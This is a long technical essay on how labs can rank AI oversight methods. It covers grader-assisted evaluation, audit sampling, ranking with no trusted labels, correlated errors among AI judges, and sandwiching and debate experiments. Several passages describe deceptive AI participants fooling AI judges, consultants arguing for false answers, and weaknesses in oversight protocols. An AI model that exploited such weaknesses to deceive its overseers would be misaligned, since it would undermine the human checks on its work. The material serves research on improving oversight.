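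In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) used GPT-4's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to grade Claude Sonnet and two hypothetical models made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. GPT-4's answers were 84% accurate, but the resulting ranking was badly wrong. The ranking of ten leading models from July 2024 was also badly wrong when they were graded against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate. A simulated grader that made random mistakes kept both rankings almost intact, even though it was only 60% accurate.

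A grader can agree with the true scores most of the time and still rank models wrongly. If its agreement rate is $r$ for every model, it can be biased by up to $1-r$ in either direction. At 85% agreement, it is only certain to order two models correctly if they differ by more than 30 points. This is a worst case, but leading models often differ by only a few points.

### Why the saving is often less than half

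Trusted labels can repair the ranking, so the main question is how many the lab still needs. Dorner and colleagues prove that when marks and labels are both yes/no, no unbiased estimate based on them can multiply the value of the labels by more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the grader agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. In that case, the grader can at most double the value of the labels, however many items it marks.

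The ceiling is two when the tested model is nearly perfect, and the same algebra gives 1.6 when it is right 80% of the time. The 1.6 ceiling applies to the weak grader in the table because it agrees with the labels 74% of the time. That grader achieves 1.06. If the tested model is right on every yes/no question that the grader gets right, and on some others too, the ceiling is only 1.125.

If the grader makes only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the model's errors, the ceiling rises to $2/\epsilon$. The close grader is wrong on 4% of items and the protocol on 20%, so $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the ceiling is 10. The grader achieves 3.8.

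In the experiments, the factor mostly stayed below two, even in some cases where theory allowed more. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the best possible factor exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers helped somewhat, but the factor for a stronger model was still below two. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem concerns the relative abilities of grader and model, so improvements in both don't weaken it.

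### Does the limit apply to oversight methods?

The main assumption is that the grader is no better at its task than the method under test. This will often hold for yes/no verdicts, because to mark a debate's verdict right or wrong, the grader has to answer the question the debate was meant to settle. If a cheap grader could do that more accurately than the debate, the lab could use the grader as its oversight method instead. The limit therefore applies to the strongest candidates, which the lab most needs to tell apart.

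A grader can still greatly reduce the number of trusted labels needed if it makes far fewer mistakes than the method it tests. This may happen when a lab uses a slower and much more accurate grader to test a small reward model that it needs to run millions of times. It may also happen when the lab gives the grader information that the method lacks, such as the published result of a study whose outcome the method had to predict.

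The theorem also assumes that the lab wants one method's score and labels a random sample of all items. A lab comparing two methods can do better without any grader by labelling only the items on which they disagree. For the earlier judges with accuracies of 80% and 75%, 95% pair accuracy requires 160 items with perfect labels. The lab would need to label only about 24 of them, which reduces the number of labels by a factor of nearly seven.

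A grader can then increase the value of the 24 labels. The better judge is right on two-thirds of the disputed items, so the limit doesn't apply to a grader that is right on more than two-thirds of them. If the grader is equally accurate whichever judge is right, it multiplies the value of the labels by about 1.2 at 70% accuracy on these items and by 2.6 at 90%. However, disputed items are probably harder than average, so the experts' labels may be least reliable on them.

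Dorner and colleagues note that choosing the weights separately for each pair of models reduces the noise further, but the results may not form a consistent ranking. Model A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A.

### Auditing the doubtful items more often

Experts' time is better spent where the grader is likely to be wrong. If item $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of being audited, and $R_i$ is 1 when the audit happens and 0 otherwise, the lab can average

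$$f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - f_i)$$

over all the graded items. This is the doubly robust label from causal inference, with an audit in place of a treatment. Suppose the grader passes a wrong verdict that has a 5% chance of an audit. Without an audit the item counts as 1, and with one it counts as $1 - 1/0.05 = -19$. The average is $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 19 = 0$, which is the correct label.

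Over $M$ graded items, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\text{Var}(Y) + E\left[(Y-f)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)\right]\right)$$

so an error on a rarely audited item is very costly. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, therefore audit each item in proportion to the expected size of the grader's error. In tests on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, this saved up to 80% or more of the labels.

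For AI evaluation, the gains so far look smaller. Kim considers 1,000 items, half in a group where $\rho^2$ is 0.8 and half in a group where it is 0.3. To match 200 ratings, the best plan takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. By the same formula, auditing both groups at the same rate would take 101. Across all the cases Kim tried, unequal rates saved at most 12.9%. When Dorner and colleagues looked at MMLU's 57 subjects separately, the factor exceeded two in only six, even when the stronger Claude graded GPT-4.

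Unequal audit rates can also make the estimate noisier. The lab has to guess where the grader is wrong, usually from the grader's own confidence. A confident mistake therefore gets a small audit probability $\pi$, and if it is audited, dividing by $\pi$ makes its correction very large. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores produce very noisy estimates. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address this by learning the audit rates from data and restricting them to smooth functions of the uncertainty score.

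A lab can set the overall audit rate from the prices of the two kinds of mark. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best constant rate as

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_Y}\cdot\frac{E[(Y-f)^2]}{\text{Var}(Y)-E[(Y-f)^2]}}$$

where $c_f$ is the price of a machine mark and $c_Y$ the price of a trusted label. If these are 5 cents and $50, the rate for the close grader in the table is 1.8%. The weak grader's squared error is larger than the variance of the labels (0.26 against 0.16), and the rule is then to label everything and drop the grader.

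The paper's most successful full-dataset test estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. It reached a given precision with about 40% of the budget that "strong" labels alone would need. But those labels came from another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap grader was a small model trained to predict them. The test therefore measures the saving when one AI model substitutes for another, and gives little idea of the saving when experts supply the labels.

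### Rankings with honest error bars

Leaderboards add a complication because their operators choose the next comparison based on earlier results. In October 2026, the confidence set for the top model on the Arena website's mathematics leaderboard ran from rank 1 to rank 29. Comparing the leading models more often narrows such sets, but the labelled comparisons are then no longer a random sample.

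Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, adapt the correction to this case by dividing by the probability of each comparison, as above. They tested it on ten models, with 10,000 labelled comparisons and 30,000 prompts that only the AI judges had marked. With labels alone, the method certified the best model in 38% of trials when comparisons were chosen at random and in 52% when it focused them on the models still in doubt. Adding the AI judges' marks raised this to 74%.

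The standard correction ignores how the comparisons were chosen. When most of them involved the leading models, its nominal 90% confidence interval almost never contained the true difference for at least one pair of models. The adapted version's intervals contained the true difference at least 88% of the time for every pair.

The gain in precision was in line with the earlier limit. The AI judges reduced the squared error by 36%, about as much as collecting 1.6 times as many labels would. The "human" preferences in this test came from a reward model, so real people might be harder to predict. Sargent and colleagues also prove that a leaderboard that phases out human comparisons of a pair can't keep estimating its win rate with the usual precision, unless the judge predicts people perfectly.

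### When the trusted labels are wrong

The grader's marks cancel out of the estimate's expected value, so the estimate converges on the average label. If the labels are wrong on average, so is the estimate. This may not matter for a public leaderboard, since Sargent and colleagues define their target as human preference. Kim likewise assumes that human ratings are the gold standard. A lab that wants to know whether verdicts are correct can't assume that the human labels are right.

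The correction can introduce errors even when the grader is perfect. In the surrogate paradox example, a perfect grader's marks alone would give the two judges' true accuracies, 64% and 62%, and rank the judges correctly. Correcting those marks with the audits would change the figures to the experts' endorsement rates, 60% and 80%, and put the worse but more persuasive judge far ahead.

A high correlation between the grader and the experts does not show that the grader is accurate. A grader that shares the experts' mistakes will also predict their labels well, so it will appear to greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed.

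Random mistakes by experts do less harm to the ranking, but they remove most of the saving. Even an excellent grader can't predict these mistakes, so its correlation with the expert labels falls. With perfect labels and unlimited items, the close grader in the table would multiply the value of the labels by 4.2. That factor drops to 1.7 if the experts are right 90% of the time, and to 1.09 if they are right 70% of the time. Experts on research reports may be no more accurate than 70%, given that they agreed with each other only 58% of the time. If so, a lab would gain almost nothing from 10,000 machine marks, even from a grader that is right 96% of the time.

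Better labels would therefore help more here than a better grader. A lab could correct the experts' quick labels in the same way, by having a panel spend several days on a random few of them. This would remove the quick labels' average error relative to the panel's labels, but not the average error in the panel's own labels.

For tasks that no panel can judge, the lab has to use the correction estimated on tasks that experts can check. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives a method for a similar problem in medicine, where a hospital wants to know how well a model will predict outcomes for patients unlike those with recorded outcomes. The method reweights the labelled cases to resemble the new ones, and assumes that cases with the same recorded features have the same outcomes in both groups. The hospital cannot test this assumption with its data. An AI lab using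 the method would have to assume that the grader is wrong no more often on uncheckable tasks than on similar-looking checkable ones.

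## Can methods be ranked with no trusted labels at all?

A lab with no trusted labels can still measure how often its AI judges agree. If the judges' errors are independent, the lab can work out each judge's accuracy from those agreement rates. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes, and even a modest overlap in errors can put the best judge last in the estimated ranking.

### Three judges and no answer key

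Suppose judges A, B and C each mark the same answers correct or incorrect. Judge $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, whether the answer is correct or not, and a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by another no more likely. By the formula given earlier for a judge and an expert, two judges agree at the rate

$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

Now write $u_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The equation becomes $2c_{ij}-1 = u_i u_j$. Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for A is

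$$u_A^2 = \frac{(2c_{AB}-1)(2c_{AC}-1)}{2c_{BC}-1}$$

If A and B agree on 65% of answers, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 60%, then $u_A^2 = 0.30 \times 0.24 / 0.20 = 0.36$. So $u_A$ is 0.6 and A is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 75% for B and 70% for C. Judges with accuracies of 20%, 25% and 30% would agree exactly as often, so the lab also has to assume that its judges do better than chance.

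The formula ranks A above B whenever A agrees with C more often than B does. In effect, C is a labeller who is right 70% of the time, so the ranking depends on the earlier condition that the labeller's errors don't favour the worse judge. A and B disagree on 35% of answers, so reaching a pair accuracy of 95% takes about 2,370 answers, none of which an expert has to label.

Suppose B and C share a weakness. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong together on 7.5% of answers. The table shows what the formula gives when they are wrong together more often than that, while every judge's true accuracy stays the same.

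| B and C both wrong | Correlation of their errors | Estimate for A (true 80%) | Estimate for B (true 75%) | Estimate for C (true 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% of answers | 0 | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| 8.5% | 0.05 | 77% | 77% | 72% |
| 12.5% | 0.25 | 71% | 85% | 78% |

One extra point of shared error brings B level with A, and five points put A last. Nobody could detect the problem from the agreement rates, because three judges with independent errors and accuracies of 71%, 85% and 78% would produce the same rates.

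### Dawid–Skene and its descendants

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method for observers who classify the same cases. It gives each observer a separate error rate for each true class, so one can be harsh and another lenient. The method starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates the observers' error rates from those labels, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

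As an example of the second step, suppose A marks an answer correct, B and C mark it incorrect, and the odds were even beforehand. A's verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.8/0.2, or 4. B's and C's verdicts divide the odds by 3 and 7/3, leaving odds of 4 to 7, or a probability of 36%. If B and C were wrong together on 12.5% of answers, the right figure would be 47%.

A larger panel doesn't eliminate errors of this kind. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method that assumes independence can keep mislabelling a fixed share of items however many judges vote, even if every judge beats chance. When nine AI judges labelled items from several datasets in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), Dawid–Skene was slightly less accurate than a simple majority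 vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

A recent descendant ranks the systems under test and the judges at the same time. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, have judges compare pairs of answers from different models. Model $i$ has a quality $s_i$, judge $k$ has a sensitivity $\gamma_k$, and the judge prefers model $i$ to model $j$ with probability

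$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

When two models differ in quality by 1, a judge with sensitivity $\gamma = 2$ prefers the better model 88% of the time, and a judge with $\gamma = 0.5$ prefers it 62% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that the judges' choices determine every model's quality and every judge's sensitivity, apart from the zero point and unit of the quality scale, as long as the models aren't all equally good and every judge favors the better model more often than not ($\gamma > 0$).

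In simulations that followed these assumptions, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true quality about 95% of the time. Intervals that treated all judges alike did worse as data accumulated. On answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, ten AI judges ranked 20 models. Weighting the judges by their sensitivities raised the ranking's correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4 scored only 0.728 to Claude-v1's 0.725, and their confidence intervals were almost identical.

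In another test, with two good judges and six poor ones, using the sensitivities raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That reference came from the same method applied to more data, so the test measures consistency more than accuracy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes judges' errors are independent once their sensitivities are known. If most of the panel prefers long answers, the method can score length as if it were quality and give the highest sensitivity to the judges that most prefer long answers.

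### When grades alone determine the ranking

Without an answer key, even unlimited grades from a judge may not determine which candidate is better. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) work out when they do.

One judge giving pass/fail grades can be enough to rank candidates without trusted labels. The judge must make mistakes at the same rates for every candidate (a condition called *strong constancy*), and it must pass good answers more often than bad ones. The candidate with the higher pass rate is then better, even though its true accuracy remains unknown. If a judge grades its own answers differently, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four candidates.

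When a judge's scale has three or more grades, the ranking can be impossible to recover even if the judge treats both candidates alike. Suppose a judge grades two candidates from 1 to 3. The first gets 20% ones, 60% twos and 20% threes, for an average of 2.00, and the second gets 45%, 15% and 40%, for an average of 1.95. If the grades are right, the first candidate is better. But the judge might give a 3 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2. The true averages would then be 1.80 and 1.90, and the second candidate would be better. Both possibilities produce the same observed grades, so grading more answers wouldn't show which candidate is better.

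Vossler and colleagues suggest stating beliefs about the judge's errors as probabilities and checking how the ranking changes under different beliefs. For a lab without labels, this favours pass/fail questions over scales, provided strong constancy holds. Strong constancy failed in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen, and the resulting ranking was reversed.

### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* uses a different kind of evidence, namely how well one party's knowledge predicts another's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate the idea with a puzzle in slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? Most people say 3, but the answer is 4. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say 3, while people who say 3 don't expect anyone to say 4. A lab that couldn't solve the puzzle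 could therefore credit whoever better predicts the other's answer. It would favour 4 even if most people said 3.

Someone who wrongly believed the answer was 5 and knew the common mistake would also win under this rule. A dishonest participant could answer at random and still predict others well. The simple rule therefore needs participants who are honest, share the same starting beliefs, and reason correctly from them.

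Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a version that doesn't ask participants for predictions. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of Bob's answer before and after reading Alice's. Alice's score is

$$\log \Pr(\text{Bob's answer} \mid \text{Alice's answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{Bob's answer})$$

If her answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, she scores 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, she scores −0.69.

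The theory behind such scores is about incentives. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser showed in 2005 that even if the truth is never observed, honest reporting can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. However, in some other equilibria everyone gives uninformative reports, and these can reward participants just as well. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, no equilibrium gives a higher reward than the honest one if all participants share the same prior beliefs. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the group is large and diverse.

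The test covered about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects. Larger Llama models generally scored higher than smaller ones, and the scores could separate honest from deceptive answers when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. An ordinary AI judge did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Small experts may work better because they can't solve the question themselves, so they rely more on the participants' answers.

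Peer prediction has a more mixed record at ranking methods. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert using tasks with known answers, so the lab still needs some labels.

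Peer prediction also depends on who the other participants are. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. A smaller expert was less affected. The same failure could happen without any intent to deceive, because if most models share a misconception, an answer that repeats it may predict the others' answers best.

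### AI models make the same mistakes

Most of these methods become unreliable when judges share errors, and recent AI models share many. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) cites *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025), which found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Their experiments also support this. On 400 preference questions from RewardBench, a test with known answers, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open models. On 300 safety questions, the three were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

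These correlations would badly distort the three-judge formula's estimates. If the three models were equally accurate and equally correlated, the formula would estimate their accuracy at 97% on the RewardBench questions and 91% on the safety questions, missing most of the actual drop.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. On RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). When a leading model was paired with a small open model, the correlation between their errors was only 0.07.

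A common way to express the loss is the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between $n$ judges' errors. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, although independent errors would have made this almost impossible. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

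Each label in that dataset was the majority view of 100 people on an often ambiguous item, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. But on RewardBench, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges.

### Discounting judges that agree too much

If judges agree partly because they share errors, a lab can try to estimate how much and discount the excess. Balasubramanian and colleagues, two of whom work only at Amazon, do this with an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ votes yes and 0 otherwise. For each true label $y$, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

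$$\exp\left(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\right)$$

The term $h_j$ controls how readily judge $j$ votes yes, and a positive $W_{jk}$ makes judges $j$ and $k$ more likely to vote yes together. As in Dawid–Skene, the method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the judges. If $W$ is the same for both labels, the result is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the overlap between judges. If $W$ differs between labels, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the label.

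In Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (2026), combining ten judges' verdicts with the paper's method instead of an ordinary weighted vote raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.2% on relevance, from 69.4% to 79.2% on toxicity, and from 73.7% to 80.6% on summaries. *From Many Voices to One* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method for finding hidden factors that influence several judges at once. It reduced the error of the combined verdicts by up to 25%.

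These large improvements are in the labels of individual items, not in the ranking of the judges or of the systems under test. Kohli also found that adjusting for correlation can make results worse. Even with weights set using true labels, one such method beat the majority vote on RewardBench but did worse on another dataset.

The measured correlation can also fall when shared errors increase. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels of some items so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong on them. Changing 20% of the labels lowered the correlation between votes from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. Yet the majority was wrong on about a fifth of the items where at least three-quarters of the judges agreed.

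### Ranking tasks instead of methods

A lab may also want to know where a single method works worst. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues studied this in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025), using classifiers for offensive tweets from 15 American cities and for product reviews in 15 categories. They recorded a classifier's mistakes in one city or category, had a second model predict its mistakes in the others, and ranked those cities or categories from fewest predicted mistakes to most.

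Language models were the best error predictors, ranking the cities and categories more consistently than measures of how much the vocabulary or meaning had changed. The rankings were more reliable when true accuracy varied more between domains and when the predicted mistakes matched the real ones. The method needs no labels in the new domains, but it does need them in the original one, where the second model learns from known mistakes. A lab could try the same approach with an AI judge, but it would need labels in the new domain to confirm that the predicted mistakes were real.

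### Which assumptions can a lab check?

With four judges, a lab can partly test whether errors are independent. Four judges have six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, and independence implies that

$$(2c_{AB}-1)(2c_{CD}-1) = (2c_{AC}-1)(2c_{BD}-1) = (2c_{AD}-1)(2c_{BC}-1)$$

In the earlier example, the lab could add a judge D that is 65% accurate and makes independent errors. If the other judges' errors are independent too, all three products are 0.036. If B and C are wrong together on 12.5% of answers, the last product doubles to 0.072, and the lab knows that the judges' errors aren't all independent. But shared errors between A and D would explain the figures equally well, and would mean that B is the best judge instead of A.

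The test can't detect an error that the whole panel shares. Suppose all the judges have learned the same conventional view, which is right on 80% of questions. Most depart from it only at random, and one of these judges follows it 95% of the time, which makes that judge right 77% of the time. A better judge departs from the view on 10% of questions, always where the view is wrong, and so is right 90% of the time. The agreement rates would pass the test perfectly, but they would measure closeness to the conventional view and rank the 77% judge above the 90% judge. This is a particular danger for oversight, where the most useful judge may be the one that catches what the others miss.

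| Approach | Assumption that determines the ranking | Can a lab check it without labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rates and Dawid–Skene | Errors are independent given the truth | Partly, with enough judges, but not for errors they all share |
| Judge-aware ranking | The quality that judges respond to is the true one | No |
| Pass/fail grades | A judge's error rates are the same for every candidate | Partly, because all such judges should rank the candidates alike |
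| Peer prediction | Participants share prior beliefs, and shared errors or collusion don't dominate | No |
| Discounting agreement | The model separates shared errors from shared knowledge | Partly, by checking how well it fits the votes |
| Predicting errors in new domains | Predicted mistakes match real ones in the new domain | No |

A few trusted labels can settle a ranking that agreement data can't, no matter how much of it the lab collects. In the three-judge example, the lab has to decide whether A is 5 points better than B or 14 points worse. A would be right on 57% of the answers where the two disagree in the first case, and on 30% in the second. About 33 correct labels on those answers would distinguish the two cases with a 5% chance of error either way.

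## Do sandwiching and debate experiments agree on which protocol is best?

The experiments agree only in part. Debate has usually beaten consultancy when the debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't. When everyone could see the same material, debate has helped some judges, made little difference to others and badly misled at least one. All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so a lab overseeing work beyond its experts' abilities has to assume that the same protocol would also work best there.

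### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study the oversight of very capable systems in *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (2021). Researchers ask non-experts to oversee a model on a task that only experts can do. The experts take no part in the oversight but check the result afterwards. This is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the overseers and that of the experts.

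For example, people with no legal training might use a model to answer questions about contracts. Half of them read a debate between two copies of the model, and the other half talk to a single consultant. They can't check the model's claims themselves, just as nobody could on a task beyond every expert. Lawyers then mark their answers to find out which protocol led to more correct ones.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a formal design and tried it on question answering in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The paper's models are long out of date, but researchers still use its design. Most now replace the experts with an answer key, and many replace the human overseers with a weaker AI model.

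Sandwiching rests on the assumption that a ranking found where experts can check also holds where they can't. Let $g_c$ be debate's lead over consultancy on checkable tasks and $g_u$ its lead on uncheckable ones. Then

$$g_c = g_u + d$$

where $d$ is a method-dependent bias. Suppose debate leads by 10 points on the contracts. On harder work its arguments become difficult to follow, and it loses 12 points relative to consultancy. Then $g_u$ is −2, and the lab picks the wrong protocol. Testing more contracts wouldn't reveal $d$.

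### Accuracy depends on how often the AI lies

Most experiments rank protocols by judge accuracy, the share of questions that the judge gets right after reading the arguments. For consultancy, accuracy depends heavily on how often the consultant argues for the truth, which the researchers set when they design the experiment.

Suppose a judge gives the consultant's answer a probability of 95% when the answer is true and 90% when it is false. In random consultancy, researchers assign the false answer half the time, so the judge gives the right answer an average probability of $0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 52.5\%$. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its side. If it chooses the right answer 95% of the time, the average rises to 90.8%. A debate that leaves the judge 80% sure of the right answer therefore scores higher than random consultancy but lower than open consultancy, even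 though the judge is equally gullible in both kinds of consultancy. Open consultancy scores higher than this debate only if the consultant is right more than 82% of the time, and a lab can't observe how often the consultant is right on tasks beyond the lab's experts.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) give an extreme example of this problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. In a protocol they call OpenTrust, the judge believes whatever the AI chooses to argue. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on grade-school mathematics questions, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well on accuracy while providing no oversight.

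They propose the *agent score difference* (ASD), which measures how much better an AI does under a protocol by telling the truth than by lying:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI argues for when that answer is true, and $p_\bot$ is the probability when it is false. The two needn't add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, they do add up to 1, because the judge reads the same transcript either way. The table applies this to the example.

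| Protocol | How often the AI argues for the truth | Average probability on the right answer | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random consultancy | 50% | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| Open consultancy | 95% | 90.8% | 0.05 |
| OpenTrust | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Debate | One debater of the two | 80% | 1.39 |

OpenTrust ranks first on accuracy and debate ranks third, but debate is far ahead on ASD because it is the only protocol here that substantially penalizes the AI for lying.

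Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the score on 100 mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and five agents, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate ranked first, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy also did worse than having the judge read a single argument without being able to reply, so the conversation may have made the judge easier to mislead. They describe the experiment as a demonstration, and it is too small to settle the ranking.

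The ASD still requires known answers, since researchers must know which answer is true before they can tell an agent to argue for or against it. It also relies on models that are instructed to lie, and a model with its own reason to deceive might lie more effectively.

### How quickly each protocol fails as the gap grows

A lab that expects its models to improve also needs to know how a protocol's success rate changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the model widens. Suppose one protocol succeeds 90% of the time when the gap is small and 45% when it is large, while another succeeds 80% and 60% of the time. A lab that tested only with a small gap would pick the first protocol, even though the second works better when the gap is large.

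In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured the gap between overseers and stronger models in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. They studied four contests: the party game Mafia, debate, finding backdoors in code, and wargames. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but all four rates fell as the overseen model grew stronger. The contests involved different tasks, so debate's higher success rate may be partly due to the questions used rather than the protocol.

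Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues looked for a similar trend within each protocol. In debate, the reward for honesty was larger when agents were more persuasive, but in consultancy there was no clear trend. This is encouraging for debate, though the agents were all models from 2024 and the judge was always the same.

### Debates about a hidden text

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a test with questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer the questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates, in which only the debaters could read the passage. In their experiment, debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

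In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between AI models, again hiding the passage from the judges. Debate helped both people and weaker AI models to judge, and optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

In an earlier study from 2024, a team led by Kenton gave AI judges mathematics, coding, logic and image questions with no information hidden. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy there, and it did not consistently do better than a judge that answered alone. Open debate, in which one debater chose its side, did slightly worse than open consultancy. That fits the example above, in which trusting a mostly truthful adviser gives high accuracy.

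When a passage is hidden from the judge, an honest debater can quote decisive evidence from it. Part of debate's early success therefore probably came from giving the judge evidence rather than helping it reason. Experts who oversee AI research may need help with both. The hidden-passage experiments are relevant if the experts haven't read the 3,000 lines of code behind a result, but the experiments with nothing hidden are a better guide if they can see all the evidence and still can't follow the argument.

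### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues studied in more detail the case where nothing is hidden from the judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A weaker judge labelled the answers of a stronger model, the proposer. In debate, the judge also saw the response of a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposer. Neither model had to defend an answer it assessed as wrong, which made consultancy a stronger alternative to debate than in most earlier studies.

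The judges were scored with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. When 80% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has a macro-F1 of only 0.44. This matters for consultancy, which tends to make judges agree with the proposer.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
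| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | under 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | under 0.01 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | under 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 0.93 |

The three large gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is less certain. With a simpler judge prompt, debate's lead over consultancy in the first row fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because consultancy improved and debate hardly changed. If a lab tests each protocol with only one prompt, the difference it measures may be partly due to the prompts.

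Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept wrong answers less often. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct answers changed little. Fewer wrong acceptances are valuable in training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for giving it.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With only five pairings, it also can't rule out that some other difference between the models mattered more.

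A judge that read only the proposer's answer and the critic's first response did as well as one that read the whole debate, so the later speeches had no measurable benefit. For labelling answers, the best protocol in this study may therefore be a single independent critique, which also takes less compute than a full debate.

### People and AI judges in the same debates

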